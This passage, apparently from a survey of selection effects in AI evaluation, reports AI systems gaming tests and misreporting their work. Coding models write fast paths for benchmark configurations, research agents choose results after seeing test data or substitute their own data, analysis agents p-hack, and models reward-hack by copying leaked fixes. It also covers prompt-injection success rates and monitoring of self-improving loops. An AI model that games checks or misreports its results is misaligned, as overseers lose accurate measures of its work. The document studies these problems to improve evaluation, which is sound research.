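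In tests with two small language models, the average cost met the limit at about the predicted λ. But changing λ barely affected how harmless GPT-4o-mini rated the Llama model's best-of-n choices. Chittepu and colleagues argue that this judge's ratings mix up helpfulness and harmlessness, since the two had a correlation of 0.73. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same judge rated answers as more harmless when a larger λ guided methods that choose one token at a time. Best-of-n may have lowered the learned cost without making the answers much safer.

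Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, aim to keep every answer within a safety limit. Their method, InferenceGuard, gives each answer a safety budget and subtracts a cost from it as the text grows. It generates several continuations at a time, keeps the most promising ones, and heavily penalises any that use up the budget. They prove that the best possible policy for this problem stays within budget with probability 1, assuming that costs are never negative and that some policy has a finite total penalty.

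The working system only approximates that ideal policy, using a limited number of samples and sometimes a trained predictor of how an answer will end. It kept 91% of answers within budget for Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, and 100% for Beaver-7B-v3, a model with it. The same type of cost score guided the search and measured its success, so harmful answers that the cost model misses would not show up in these results. Ji and colleagues left testing against deliberate attempts to bypass the safeguards for future work.

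A third approach, *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026), checks an answer claim by claim as the model writes it. If a safety model flags a claim, the system goes back to the start of that claim and tries again. The researchers use test data to calculate an upper limit on the risk that holds with high probability, but they define risk by the safety model's own score.

Rewriting flagged claims does not always give the same mix of answers as generating whole answers and keeping only those that pass, although Kang and colleagues state that it does. Suppose a model starts half its answers with opening A and half with opening B, and the safety model accepts both. The safety model accepts only a tenth of the continuations after A, and half of those it accepts are unsafe. Every continuation after B is safe and passes. If the system starts again from the beginning after each rejection, 4.5% of its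 final answers are unsafe. If it keeps the opening and rewrites only what follows, half its answers still start with A, so 25% are unsafe. The way a system retries can therefore raise the risk more than fivefold, even without a reward model to rank the results.

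## Experiments: loops that keep whatever scores better

Many systems that improve prompts, programs or agents use the adaptive loop described earlier, which keeps any change that raises the score and builds the next round on it. Researchers call this rule *greedy acceptance*.

Most such loops reuse the same small set of test questions in every round, which lets luck accumulate. Suppose two instructions are equally good, but on one question in ten, only one of them leads to the right answer. The difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points on 16 questions, compared with about 2 points on 256, so a loop using 16 questions will often accept a change that achieves nothing. A later version can replace the lucky one only by scoring even higher on the same questions, so the score of the version the loop keeps never falls, even if its true accuracy does.

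### How far the score runs ahead of accuracy

Hu and Tang measured this in loops where Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (the TREC dataset), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each loop began with a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question" and ran for about 20 rounds, with four rewrites per round. The trusted measure was accuracy on 600 held-out questions per task.

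On TREC, the first rewrite usually helped. After the first round, only 4 to 39% of rewrites were better than the version they would have replaced, depending on the model and task. The average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Using a larger model to write them changed these figures little. A loop like this chooses mostly among rewrites that lower accuracy, so its scoring errors matter a great deal.

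Hu and Tang then ran a larger study whose hypotheses they had fixed in advance, with eight runs for each of four combinations of model and task. On average, the final version's score exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

The table shows how the inflation grew during these runs. The figures are averages in percentage points, minus any inflation the starting instruction already had by chance.

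| Selection questions | Rounds 1–3 | Rounds 4–10 | Rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.6 | 11.8 | 13.6 |
| 64 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| 256 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

The growth slows, perhaps because luck makes the current version's score harder to beat. If that version scores 10 points too high, a challenger without the same luck must be 10 points better to match it. Hu and Tang call this *lock-in*. With 16 questions, changes accepted after an earlier success overstated their gains by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 points their model predicts for fresh questions. This is consistent with lock-in but doesn't prove it.

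Drawing new questions every round would remove the hurdle, but it made the results worse in the one comparison that Hu and Tang ran. With 64 questions and three runs of each kind, the loops with fresh questions accepted 33 changes, of which 39% were harmful, while the loops that reused their questions accepted 16, of which 25% were harmful. The final gain in accuracy was 14.4 points with fresh questions and 21.3 points with reused ones. Three runs are too few to be conclusive, and the loops with fresh questions also had fewer valid rewrites to choose from. But the result makes sense if most rewrites are harmful, because each new set of questions gives a bad rewrite another chance to look good.

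A loop with an inflated score can still have made real gains. On TREC, the smaller model's held-out accuracy rose by 13.7 points with 16 selection questions and by 24.2 points with 256. On Banking77 with 16 questions, the loops' own scores rose by 12.5 points, but held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points. Someone who saw only the loops' own scores would have thought both tasks had gone well.

The problem was worse when the starting instruction was already good. Hu and Tang had a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, try to improve a competent instruction. Over eight runs with 16 questions, the reported gains averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the true changes were −1.5 and +0.2 points.

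They also tested GEPA, a published optimiser that builds up a pool of prompts and returns the one with the best validation score. With 16 validation questions, GEPA's scores implied a gain of 45.0 points on TREC, of which 18.5 were real. With 256 questions, they implied 17.0 points, and the real gain was 19.0. Both versions had the same budget of 2,250 evaluations, so the one with fewer questions could build a pool of 91 prompts instead of 9. The extra search seems to have made up for the noisier choices, and the two versions returned about equally good prompts. Only one of them came with a believable score. (GEPA's developers report their published results on separate test data, so this finding doesn't affect those results.)

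A larger validation set did improve the prompts from another optimiser, MIPROv2. Its real gain on TREC rose from 5.8 points with 16 questions to 11.4 with 256, but the larger set required 16 times as many evaluations.

### Stricter rules for accepting a change

If greedy acceptance lets through too many lucky changes, a loop could demand stronger evidence. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a rule that works like a betting game. The current and changed versions answer the same questions, one at a time, and questions that both get right or both get wrong don't count. The loop starts with a stake of 1 and bets half of its stake on the changed version each time. The stake is multiplied by 1.5 when only the changed version is right, and by 0.5 when only the current version is right. The loop accepts the change as soon as the stake reaches 20, and rejects it if the questions run out first.

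If the change is no improvement, wins are no more likely than losses, and the stake doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the stake then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, however long the game lasts. The loop can therefore check the stake after every question and stop early without correcting for the repeated checks. Eight wins in a row are enough to reach 20 times the starting stake, because 1.5⁸ is about 25.6, and with one loss it takes ten wins.

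ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen models, using 40 questions for selection and a separate 120 for the audit. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction that the loop could remove. Greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, and 30 to 42% of them brought no improvement in the audit. PACE made one change per run, removing the harmful instruction. In another experiment, the models' answers varied at random and no large improvement was available. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72 to 100% of them brought no improvement. PACE made fewer than one change per run. In the first experiment, a simpler test with a fixed number of questions did as well as PACE, so most of the benefit there came from requiring some evidence before accepting a change.

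The 5% limit applies to each proposed change separately, so a hundred useless proposals could still lead to five false acceptances on average. If the loop writes four versions and tests only the highest-scoring one on the same questions, the limit for that round rises to 4 × 5%, or 20%. The proof also treats each proposal's results as a fresh series of bets, which is doubtful when earlier results on the same questions helped shape the proposal. ZayxShawn relies on the experiments, rather than the theorem, to show that PACE still works in that case.

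A cleaner record of changes may not produce a better final version. Hu and Tang compared several acceptance rules on single decisions, each with 16 fresh questions. Greedy decisions lowered true accuracy by 0.47 points on average. PACE raised it by only 0.02 points, because 16 questions rarely provide enough wins for it to accept a change. The best rule raised accuracy by 0.28 points. It used pilot runs to estimate how often changes help and set its threshold accordingly.

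These advantages disappeared over complete runs with reused questions. The calibrated rule ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average. A rule that chose a rewrite on half the questions and confirmed it on the other half ended 1.6 points below. Both differences could be due to chance, but neither rule appeared better than greedy acceptance. A conventional significance test accepted only three changes in 32 runs and missed 7 to 12 points of real improvement on TREC. Hu and Tang did not include PACE in this part of the study.

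The two papers conflict less than they seem to. In ZayxShawn's first experiment, all the rules reached the same final accuracy with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so the extra changes accepted under greedy acceptance did little damage. The clearest harm was in the second experiment, where the weakest model lost 4.9 points. Hu and Tang saw a similar decline in their early runs, but it did not recur in the larger study.

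Safety is a better reason than accuracy to prefer strict rules. A rewritten prompt could drop a warning or a restriction that none of the test questions touch. A loop that makes 15 pointless changes has 15 chances to do this, and its score would not reflect the loss. Neither paper measured side effects of this kind, so how often they happen is unknown.

### Measuring what the loop achieved

A team can leave the loop unchanged and check its result afterwards. Hu and Tang scored the starting version and a late version on 64 questions that had not been used for selection. This check takes 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of what a loop with 16 selection questions uses. The loops' own scores overstated the gain by 10.8 points on average, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 15.5 points. The check removed the average bias and reduced the typical error to 5.7 points.

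That is still a large error when the average true gain was 6.2 points. With 128 audit questions, the error fell to 4.4 points, and Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take several hundred questions. Safety audits need even more, because serious failures are rare. By the 3/m rule, 64 answers without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 5%.

Shrinking the scores, as Smith and Winkler recommend, requires no extra evaluations if the loop estimates the noise from its own records. Shrinkage also removed almost all the average bias, but the typical error was 10.7 points because it was too strong on TREC and too weak on the other two tasks. A loop can estimate noise from the differences between its candidates, but those differences don't show the errors that all the candidates share from reused questions.

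*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate way to report results, called SIREN. After the search, the team freezes a shortlist of the best prompts and takes a new set of questions. SIREN splits these questions in two at random, using one part to set each prompt's weight and the other to score the weighted mixture. It repeats this with ten different splits and averages the results. It also calculates a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the weights and the scores.

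The researchers tested this on mathematics and law questions with 11 language models. Choosing the prompt that scored highest on all the new questions and reporting that same score gave figures that were on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points.

This comparison makes the winner's score look worse than it is, because the reference value is for a mixture of prompts rather than the winner. In these experiments, SIREN gave each prompt a weight proportional to e^score, with scores between 0 and 1. Two prompts with accuracies of 30% and 40% would get weights of 47.5% and 52.5%, which is close to choosing at random. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this difference in what the methods measure accounts for part of the gap.

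Another of their comparisons gives a fairer estimate of how much luck raised the winner's score. They picked the top prompt using one part of the questions, scored it on the other part, and averaged the results over the splits. These averages were 0.7 to 0.9 points below the winner's reported score, so luck probably explains less than one point. For one of the models, Yi-1.5, the top prompt scored 21.1% on held-out questions, compared with 19.6% for the default prompt, so a team that planned to use only the top prompt would have been right to do so. SIREN's estimate for the tuned prompts was lower, at 19.3%, which suggests that tuning had failed.

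When two prompts are nearly tied, a tiny change in the data can switch the winner, which makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. The mixture is meant to reduce this problem. In simulations of near-ties, intervals meant to be right 95% of the time were right 89.8% of the time for a strict winner and 93.7 to 96.0% of the time for the mixture. SIREN is therefore most useful to a team that spreads its requests over several prompts. Its guarantee applies only to the finished search and doesn't cover how well a second run of the same search would do.

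### Programs written for the measured case

A loop can also accumulate changes that work extremely well in the tested cases and badly everywhere else. Víctor Gallego studied this in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, where three advanced models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) tried to speed up graphics processor programs for 10 scientific and 12 cryptographic tasks. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, a model rewrote the current program, and the loop kept the new version if it gave correct results and ran faster on a few configurations (choices of settings, such as input size), usually three. The instructions required the programs to handle other settings too. Gallego then tested the final program on one configuration that the loop had not used.

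In 53 cases, the final program was at least 5% faster than the starting program on the measured configurations. In 16 of these (30%), it gave wrong results on the held-out configuration or was not at least 5% faster there.

One cryptographic task has a setting called d, which was 2 in every measured configuration. Opus 4.7 wrote a separate fast path for d = 2 and described it as "the benchmark case". Its program ran 8.1 times as fast as the original on the measured configurations but 10% slower on the held-out one, where d was 3. The loop's feedback did not depend on performance at values of d other than 2, so it did not select for a program that handled both cases well.

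Wrong results are worse than slow code. Gemini 3.1 Pro made another program 36 times as fast, but the faster version contained a slightly wrong constant in a section that none of the measured configurations used. It therefore passed every correctness test during the search and failed on the held-out configuration. This is the most worrying case for safety, because repeating the same tests would never have revealed the error.

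Special branches are easy to spot by reading the code, but some failures had no such branch. In one task, Opus 4.7 rewrote a shared routine, which doubled the speed when the program used it three times. The held-out configuration used it 15 times, which overloaded the processor's fast memory and cut the speed to a third of the original.

Gallego attributes nine of the 16 failures to tuning for the measured configurations, two to wrong code that the search never ran, and three to methods that suited only the measured data or sizes. The other two were harmless, because the hardware was already at its limit and no program could have been much faster. Without those two, 14 of the 53 apparent successes (26%) had a real fault.

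### What happens when the held-out case is known

For three tasks, the description given to the models mistakenly revealed the held-out configuration. Some models then wrote a fast path for that configuration too, and their programs passed the final test. In the 30% figure, these programs count as successes.

Gallego reran the three tasks with all three models, once with the original descriptions and once with the revealing details removed. Four of the nine programs written from the original descriptions had a special branch for the held-out configuration. All four branches disappeared when the details were removed. In one case this exposed a failure. GPT-5.5's program had been 2.3 times as fast as the original on the held-out configuration, but its replacement was 32% slower than the original. The number of passes hardly changed, rising from seven of nine to eight, because most of the programs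 worked well without a special branch.

Keeping a held-out case secret doesn't help if a model can guess it. Without being given the details, GPT-5.5 wrote a branch for one held-out setting, a width of 32 bytes, which is standard in that kind of cryptography. The program still deserved to pass because it had optimised the other widths equally well. Gallego recommends choosing held-out cases that don't appear on any standard list. Two of his tests caught programs tuned for particular grid sizes because the held-out sizes, 192 and 1,536, were not powers of two.

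These results come from one type of chip and one run per model and task. When Gallego repeated three of Opus 4.7's runs, one speed-up did not recur. The slowdown on the task with the setting d recurred at almost the same size, but this time the program had no branch for d = 2 and was badly tuned in a different place. An AI system classified the causes of the failures, and a second AI grader gave the same classification in 15 of 21 cases. The failure rate is therefore uncertain, but the individual examples are reliable because anyone can check them by running the published programs.

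### Why the leaked-information guarantee is useless here

The guarantee based on bits of feedback, described earlier, needs far more test cases than these loops had. Gallego uses a version that covers every program the loop tries, which adds one bit to the count.

Suppose a loop runs for ten rounds and learns only whether each program beat the current one, which is ten bits of feedback. With three configurations and 95% confidence, the guarantee limits the overstatement to 133% of the range of scores. No score can be wrong by more than 100% of its range, so the guarantee is uninformative. The real loops also received detailed timings, which could carry up to 1,920 bits over ten rounds and raise the limit to about 1,490%. Lowering the limit to 10% would take about 530 configurations with yes-or-no feedback, or about 67,000 with detailed timings.

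The limit is weak mainly because there are only three configurations. Even for a single program chosen without feedback, it would be 71%. The guarantee also assumes that the configurations are drawn at random from future use, but Gallego chose his by hand.

Gallego constructs a loop that exploits yes-or-no feedback, showing that a better proof could not remove the problem entirely. In his example, test items fall into 12 equally common groups, and a program can detect an item's group and trade good results on one group for bad results on another. In a random test set of 48 items, some groups will appear more often than others by chance. The loop compares the groups in pairs, using six yes-or-no answers to find which group in each pair is more common in the test set. It then builds a program that does well on those groups and badly on the rest. The program's true average is unchanged, but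 in Gallego's simulation its measured score rises by about 14 percentage points.

### Old scores after the rules change

A score that is accurate when the loop records it can become misleading later. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied loops in which an AI editor tried to make permission-checking programs cheaper to run. The starting program asked for permission before every protected action. The editor could save money by storing the answer and asking again only when the user's access token got a new version number. Programs that did this passed all the tests.

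The researchers then changed the rules. Under one of the new rules, a permission could depend on someone else's permission earlier in a chain, and withdrawing the earlier permission did not change the token's version number. A program that relied on the stored answer would therefore keep acting without permission. The starting program was still correct because it checked for permission every time.

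In the main experiment, the loops used parts of two existing systems, OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which store past programs and their scores in an archive. When the loops kept using scores from before the change, 22 of 48 runs were still using an unsafe program after 100 rounds, although the archive in each of those runs contained a correct one. All 22 runs had GPT-5.6 Sol as the editor. The runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the editor produced no unsafe programs here, though many of their programs refused actions that the rules allowed.

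Rescoring the archive with tests that covered the new rules solved the problem on the study's main test suite. After 60 rounds, none of the 48 programs was unsafe, and all carried out every permitted action. Three programs were still unsafe on a separate set of tests that combined events in new ways, compared with 25 when the loops used the old scores.

Which program the loop rechecks also matters. In a related experiment with 72 runs, rechecking only the program the editor was about to revise left 22 unsafe programs in use. Rechecking the program about to run left none on the main suite, even when the editor was revising an unsafe one.

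Another danger is that when every candidate fails, many loops keep the current version, even if it has just failed the same test. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same 42 unsafe programs to repair. In 14 cases, the current program and both proposed repairs failed, so keeping the current program left an unsafe one running. Returning to the starting program restored safety in all 14 cases, but this was guaranteed because the starting program was correct by design. The experiment does show that every option can fail even when capable models propose the repairs.

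A fallback can also go out of date. After the rules changed, the latest program to have passed the full old test suite was unsafe in 20 of 72 runs. The paper therefore recommends returning only to a program that passes the current tests, and pausing if there isn't one. It also mattered which version was edited. When three weaker editors tried to repair the 42 programs, 14 were still unsafe after six rounds of editing the failed version, but only one was when the editors went back to the original.

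The search was still beneficial with these precautions. In 288 runs under unchanged rules, loops that returned to a program passing the current tests all ended with a correct program, which used on average over 43% fewer computing resources than the original. That figure excludes testing, which could use more resources than the improved program saves if it runs only a few times.

The researchers designed the rule changes to break this kind of shortcut, so 22 in 48 does not estimate how often it would happen in practice. The experiment does identify a risk that statistical corrections can't address, because the old scores were not due to luck. A Bonferroni correction for the number of programs tried would have changed nothing.

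### What each safeguard achieved

Held-out tests exposed exaggerated progress in Hu and Tang's loops and hidden faults in Gallego's programs, but they could not improve what the loops kept because the loops never received the results. Fresh questions in every round made the choices worse in the only comparison available. Fresh tests after a change of rules removed most of the unsafe programs. Fallback rules handled rounds in which nothing passed, as long as the fallback itself still passed.

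Rerunning the whole loop until a final version passes a held-out test makes that test part of the search, so the usual corrections apply.

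## Observation: selection in published AI results

A public leaderboard becomes part of a search if developers can submit many versions of a model and publish only the best score. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena enter a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into an Arena score, which accounts for the strength of each model's opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited the site using data on 2 million of these contests, 243 models and 42 developers. It found that the site let some developers test several versions privately and withhold the scores they didn't want to publish.

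"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that Meta tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena from January to March 2025, and Google tested 10. Meta's 27 all appeared in the month before it released its Llama 4 models, and it had another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Choosing one model out of 27 is 4.8 bits of selection. No academic laboratory tested a private version in those months.

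### How much private testing raises a score

Singh and colleagues simulated a developer who tests several versions and publishes the best. They put the gain at about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. The two figures can't describe the same simulation, because the gain grows with the number of versions. The gain also depends on how widely the scores vary. If the scores are normally distributed, the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27.

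A small test on the real site shows better how much is due to luck. The researchers submitted the same model twice under different names, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If these are 95% margins, the standard error is about 11 points, and the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high on average.

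Any further gain has to come from real differences between versions. The researchers submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. That gap is about twice its standard error, so part of it is probably real. Scoring a model only on votes collected after its release would remove the gain from luck but not the gain from choosing a better version.

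A version that Arena voters really prefer may still be no better at anything else. Private testing also gives developers more of the site's requests to train on, and a developer that trains on them and submits again is running an adaptive search. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model benefited little on other tasks.

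The researchers disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, and that they began the audit after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its rivals. They accept that private testing has legitimate uses during development. They propose publishing every submitted score permanently and limiting each developer to a stated number of private versions, such as three at a time. Readers would then know n and could correct for it.

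### Undisclosed test settings

Developers also choose how to run a benchmark, which can affect the score as much as the choice of model. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes Epoch AI's analysis of settings that developers rarely disclose. On the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, one model's score ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the settings. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs, changing the scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and runs its attempts) moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

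Epoch AI's figures show how much developers could raise their scores through selection, but not how often they do this. A developer that tries five scaffolds and reports the best result has searched over five candidates, even if it tested only one model. A better scaffold can be a real improvement, unlike a lucky result, but only customers who use the same scaffold benefit.

A model's score also depends on which company runs it for customers. GLM-4.6, an open-weight model, scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond with some providers and below 40% with others, because of faults such as truncated answers and settings that were passed on incorrectly. A customer could therefore receive a much worse system than the one the developer tested, even if the published score involved no selection.

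### AI systems that choose which experiment to report

An AI system that does research can plan and run many experiments, then write a paper about one of them. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied how two such systems, the open-source programs Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, choose what to report. The researchers invented a task about classifying strings of coloured shapes so that the programs couldn't have seen it in their training data.

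A careful researcher chooses a method by its results on validation data and uses the test data only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects and ranked them from best to worst. At first, the experiments with better training and validation results also had better test results. The researchers then reversed only the test results. A system that ignored the test data would have made the same choices as before.

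Both systems chose the experiment with the worst validation results more often when it had the best test result. Over 200 trials, The AI Scientist v2 never chose this experiment when its test result was also the worst, but chose it 49% of the time after the test results were reversed. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%.

The reversal created a much larger conflict between validation and test results than normal, so these rates don't measure how much a typical paper's scores are inflated. At an accuracy near 70%, choosing the best of five equally good methods would inflate the score by only about half a percentage point with the 10,000 test items used here, but by about five points with 100 items.

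More seriously, the systems sometimes replaced the data. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test items, so a valid score should not have been much above 80% or 70%. In four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported 97% to 100%. It had used a subset of the data or made up its own, and its papers did not always mention this.

Selecting results after seeing the test data is hard to detect from the finished paper. The researchers had an AI auditor check 200 projects for this practice, half of them affected. With only the paper, the auditor flagged 32% of the affected projects and 25% of the others, so a flag was very weak evidence. When it also had the logs and code, it flagged 67% and 27%, still missing a third of the affected projects.

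### Coding agents that search for a finding

AI agents that analyse data, like human researchers, can try many analyses and report the one that worked. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave the coding agent Claude Code data on 100 people and asked for interesting patterns. The agent compared every pair of variables and reported the strongest result, that people with more education had fewer leisure activities each month (p = 0.019). Ten unrelated variables form 45 pairs, and if the tests were independent, the smallest p-value would be 0.019 or lower 58% of the time. The agent disclosed that it had tried every pair, so a careful reader can discount the result.

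In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) measured how often this produces false findings. They simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, measured after 6 and 12 months. They asked coding agents for a "compelling, defensible finding" and let them choose the outcome, participants and statistical model.

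An analysis fixed in advance would give a significant result 5% of the time. The four agents reported one 54% to 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. Picking the best of 15 independent tests would give a rate of 54%, the best of 41 would give 88%, and the best of 76 would give 98%. The agents' searches therefore amounted to at least 3.9 to 6.3 bits of selection. The agents may have tried more analyses than these counts, because related analyses tend to succeed or fail together.

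The request for a compelling finding probably explains much of this. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) cites two studies in which agents inflated their estimates when explicitly told to, but a request that hinted at the desired answer had only a modest effect. In its own experiments, agents given different personas explored different analyses of the same data, and many of the resulting reports passed a review of their methods. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes similar work by Bertran and others, in which 86% of AI analysts' reports passed an independent AI review. The choice of model and persona could still shift the conclusions even among sound reports, so the choice between analyses can be unjustified even when each one is defensible.

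### Correcting an agent's p-value by rerunning it

Unlike a human researcher, an agent can repeat a project with no memory of the first attempt. Gunsilius and colleagues use this ability to correct the p-value after the search.

The method draws many small random samples from the original data and runs the agent's chosen analysis on each. It sorts the samples into two groups: those where the p-value is at least as low as the original, and those where it is higher. Fresh copies of the agent then receive the original instructions with samples from both groups. If they choose the same analysis more often for samples in the first group, the agent was selecting on results.

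Suppose the original p-value is 3%, and the agent chooses the same analysis in 60% of the favourable samples and 20% of the others. The corrected p-value is:

(0.03 × 0.6) / (0.03 × 0.6 + 0.97 × 0.2) = 8.5%

The correction multiplies the p-value by 2.8 because the agent is 2.8 times as likely to choose this analysis when it looks favourable as it is overall. This factor can't exceed one divided by the overall chance of choosing the analysis. An agent that takes the best of n equally promising analyses chooses each with probability 1/n, so the factor is at most n, and the correction is never stricter than Bonferroni.

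In simulations, the method brought the rate of false findings down to nearly 5%. It also revealed behaviour that the agents' own accounts did not. In a study of immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search but still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. Given well-known data on the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept choosing the same analysis regardless of the result. Some agents corrected their p-values for multiple comparisons, but this didn't solve the problem, because they had already seen the data when they decided which comparisons to count.

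The method takes a lot of computation. In tests on data from published economics papers, each correction required 240 further runs. It also needs an agent that chooses the same analysis fairly often, which is unlikely after a request as vague as "find me something interesting". It corrects only for the agent's selection, so if a person rewrites the request until a good result appears, the reruns don't reproduce that additional search.

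### What readers need to know

To interpret a winning result, a reader needs to know how many candidates there were, what check was used to choose among them, what happened to the rest, and how the winner did on a test that was not used to choose it.

The first two are easy to confuse. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each task in one half of a benchmark and a 5% chance in the other half. With one attempt per task, its accuracy is 47.5%. With 16 attempts per task, at least one is right on 78% of the tasks. A developer could truthfully publish 78%, but a user who couldn't recognise the right attempt and picked one at random would still get 47.5%. The published figure is informative only if the developer says whether a selector chose one answer or the benchmark's grader counted a task as solved when any of the 16 answers was correct.

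Missing runs also affect reported scores. According to The Decoder, technical problems meant that OpenAI could run only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models. If a model solved 70% of the 477, counting the other 23 as failures would lower its score to 67%. That change is small, and readers can calculate it only because the number of tasks run is public.

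A single-attempt safety figure can make a system look safer than it is. The startup Gray Swan tests how often hidden instructions in a document or web page can take control of a model. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives a "probability of compromise across 15 different attacks" of 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If 2.3% is the chance that at least one of the 15 attacks works, a typical attack succeeds about 0.15% of the time. If it is the average success rate of one attack, someone who tried all 15 could succeed up to about 30% of the time, assuming the attacks work independently.

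Some developers disclose the size of a search, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for the machine-checked proofs described earlier. But the size of the search matters much more for a benchmark score or an AI judge's approval than for such a proof.

It also helps to know whether anyone checked how the model got its score. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, states that its staff read transcripts by hand for all its published capability tests to make sure that cheating has not inflated the results. Reading transcripts can expose a model that copied or hard-coded an answer, but it doesn't reveal how many other runs or settings someone tried, so readers need both kinds of information.

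### Forecasting from a small test

A developer may test a model on a thousand requests and then release it to users who send billions. Every output reaches someone, so a single failure matters no matter how many other answers are good. Ordinary use therefore resembles a search that selects the worst output, even though nobody is choosing among them.

If request i has a probability pᵢ of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is:

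1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

When all the probabilities are equal, this is the best-of-n limit described earlier. In practice they vary enormously, and a few requests carry most of the risk. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how dangerous the worst requests will be in a much larger sample.

Jones and colleagues first estimate the probability that each test request produces a harmful answer, even if no harmful answer appears. For a particular harmful sentence, they can calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. Let Q(n) be the harmful-answer probability that only one request in n exceeds. They found that −ln Q(n) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. They estimate this factor from the ten most dangerous test requests and use it to extrapolate to larger n.

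Suppose the worst 1 in 100 requests each have at least a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and the worst 1 in 1,000 have at least a 1 in 10,000 chance. If Q is this minimum chance, −ln Q has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, or to two-thirds of its earlier value. Multiplying by two-thirds again gives 6.1, so the worst 1 in 10,000 should have at least a 0.2% chance. The forecast is 1.7% for the worst 1 in 100,000 and 6.5% for the worst one in a million. A test of 1,000 requests would probably produce no harmful answers, but the probabilities measured in it would be enough to forecast this rise.

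The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some misses were large enough to bring the average error to 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

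Forecasts of the total risk based on 1,000 test requests were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average. That is accurate enough to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk, but not to certify that a risk is below a particular limit. The largest tests covered about a thousand times as many requests as the sample, and a forecast for billions of requests would have to extrapolate much further. Jones and colleagues also assume that future requests resemble the test requests, which would not hold if attackers learned from their failures.

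### Choosing the best of many runs when some cheat

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. The Decoder reports that a coding model called IQuest-Coder recently beat much larger models on SWE-bench. The test environment accidentally contained the later history of each software project, and the model copied the fixes from there.

Gray Swan measured how often current models do this in 25 scenarios. According to UA.News, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate at 0.8%, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were at 4.1%. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

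These figures describe single runs. If a team runs a model n times on the same task and keeps the run with the highest score, the chance that it keeps a hack is at most 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of a hack in a single run.

| Model | One run | Best of 4, at most | Best of 16, at most | Best of 64, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 3.2% | 12% | 40% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 15% | 49% | 93% |
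| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |

Such a limit would be far too pessimistic for most kinds of unsafe output. Reward hacks are different because they raise the score the team uses to choose an output. How close the risk comes to the limit depends mainly on how hard the task is to do honestly.

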